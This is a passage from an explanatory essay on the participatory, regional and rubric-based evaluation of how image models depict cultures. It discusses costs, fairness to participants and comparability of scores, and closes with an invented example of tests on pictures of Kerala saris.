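Any method that relies on participants raises the question of who speaks for a community. Johnson and colleagues treat their participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives. They acknowledge that they recruited through their own networks and that dropping disputed criteria could favour dominant views. A lot could depend on who is chosen. For example, many makers of the *mridangam*, a drum, are Dalit Christians, while many of its best-known players are Brahmins, and the two groups might disagree about what a picture of it should include. CAIRE doesn't need participants, but it relies instead on the people who write Wikipedia.

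Scores are also hard to compare across communities when each sets its own standards. If pictures meet each criterion 90% of the time and the criteria are unrelated, 59% would pass a five-item rubric (0.9⁵), but only 35% would pass a ten-item one (0.9¹⁰). So although 40% of the guide canes passed and only 10% of the *mridangams* did, this doesn't prove that image models serve blind people in Britain better than people in Tamil Nadu. Comparing two models on the same rubric is much safer. Rubrics are far more useful to a developer who wants to know what to fix than to a regulator who wants to rank countries.

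Participation takes time as well. The 37 people in Qadri and colleagues' study spent a total of about 148 hours in workshops, not counting earlier tasks. Repeating Johnson and colleagues' workshops in all 28 Indian states, with about nine people in each, would take about 250 participants and cover only 56 objects. Johnson and colleagues accept that their approach isn't feasible for the thousands of communities a large AI company would have to consider. They suggest starting with a rubric written by a language model, asking a few community members to check it, and holding full workshops only where the members' views differ a lot from the rubric.

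Involving communities in evaluation can also exploit them. Participants in Kiden and colleagues' workshops feared that companies would extract cultural knowledge and leave communities with no control over it. One suggested that image models should refuse to depict small communities that don't want to take part. Johnson and colleagues paid British participants £75 and Indian participants 500 rupees, which was worth less than £5. Even allowing for lower prices in India, the difference is large. The researchers warn that participants may never get better pictures from their work, and recommend telling them so in advance. A fairer arrangement would give the community ownership of the rubric or the photographs, so that a company would have to ask before using them.

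### One image model, three tests for India

An example with invented pictures and results illustrates the choice between these methods. Suppose an evaluator asks an image model for 100 pictures of a woman in a Kasavu sari and tests them in three ways. A panel from all over India judges whether each picture looks Indian. A panel from Kerala judges whether each picture looks right for Kerala. Finally, someone applies a rubric written with people from Kerala, which requires an off-white sari with a gold border.

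| What the pictures show | Number | National label | Regional label | Community rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Japanese kimono | 5 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A red silk sari in the style of Varanasi | 50 | Pass | Fail | Fail, for the colour |
| An off-white sari with a silver border | 25 | Pass | Panel divided | Fail, for the border |
| A correct sari | 20 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Share that passes** | 100 | **95%** | **20% to 45%** | **20%** |

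With the national label, the evaluator would detect only the kimonos. That would catch a model with almost no pictures of India in its training data, and she could compare the 95% with a similar score for Japan. But she would miss the model's main fault, replacing a southern sari with a northern one.

The regional panel would detect this substitution. Similar tests for other states could show whether the model performed worse for Kerala than for Punjab. The range of 20% to 45% depends on how the evaluator counts the silver borders. Some shops in Kerala do sell such saris, so the panel's disagreement would be informative, and she should report it rather than force a majority decision.

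The developer could use the rubric to see what to fix, first the colour and then the border. But the rubric would also fail the silver-bordered saris that some people in Kerala wear, because a rubric treats what one group agreed on as a rule. It would not cover the state's boats, kitchens or churches, which would need their own rubrics. If the evaluator used GPT-4o to apply the rubric, the score might also be too high. In Johnson and colleagues' study, GPT-4o passed 21% of the sari pictures while the researcher passed 12%, and it passed 17% of the racing boats while the researcher passed none.

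All three tests could miss a lack of variety in the 20 correct pictures. If every picture showed a young woman lighting a lamp in a temple, each would pass, but the set would leave out older women, offices, buses and everyone in Kerala who isn't Hindu. People would notice these omissions only by looking at the pictures together, as the participants in Qadri and colleagues' workshops did. An evaluator with a small budget could therefore use the national label for every subject, hire regional panels for subjects where regions are known to differ, and hold workshops only when a panel is divided or the pictures pass but look too alike.
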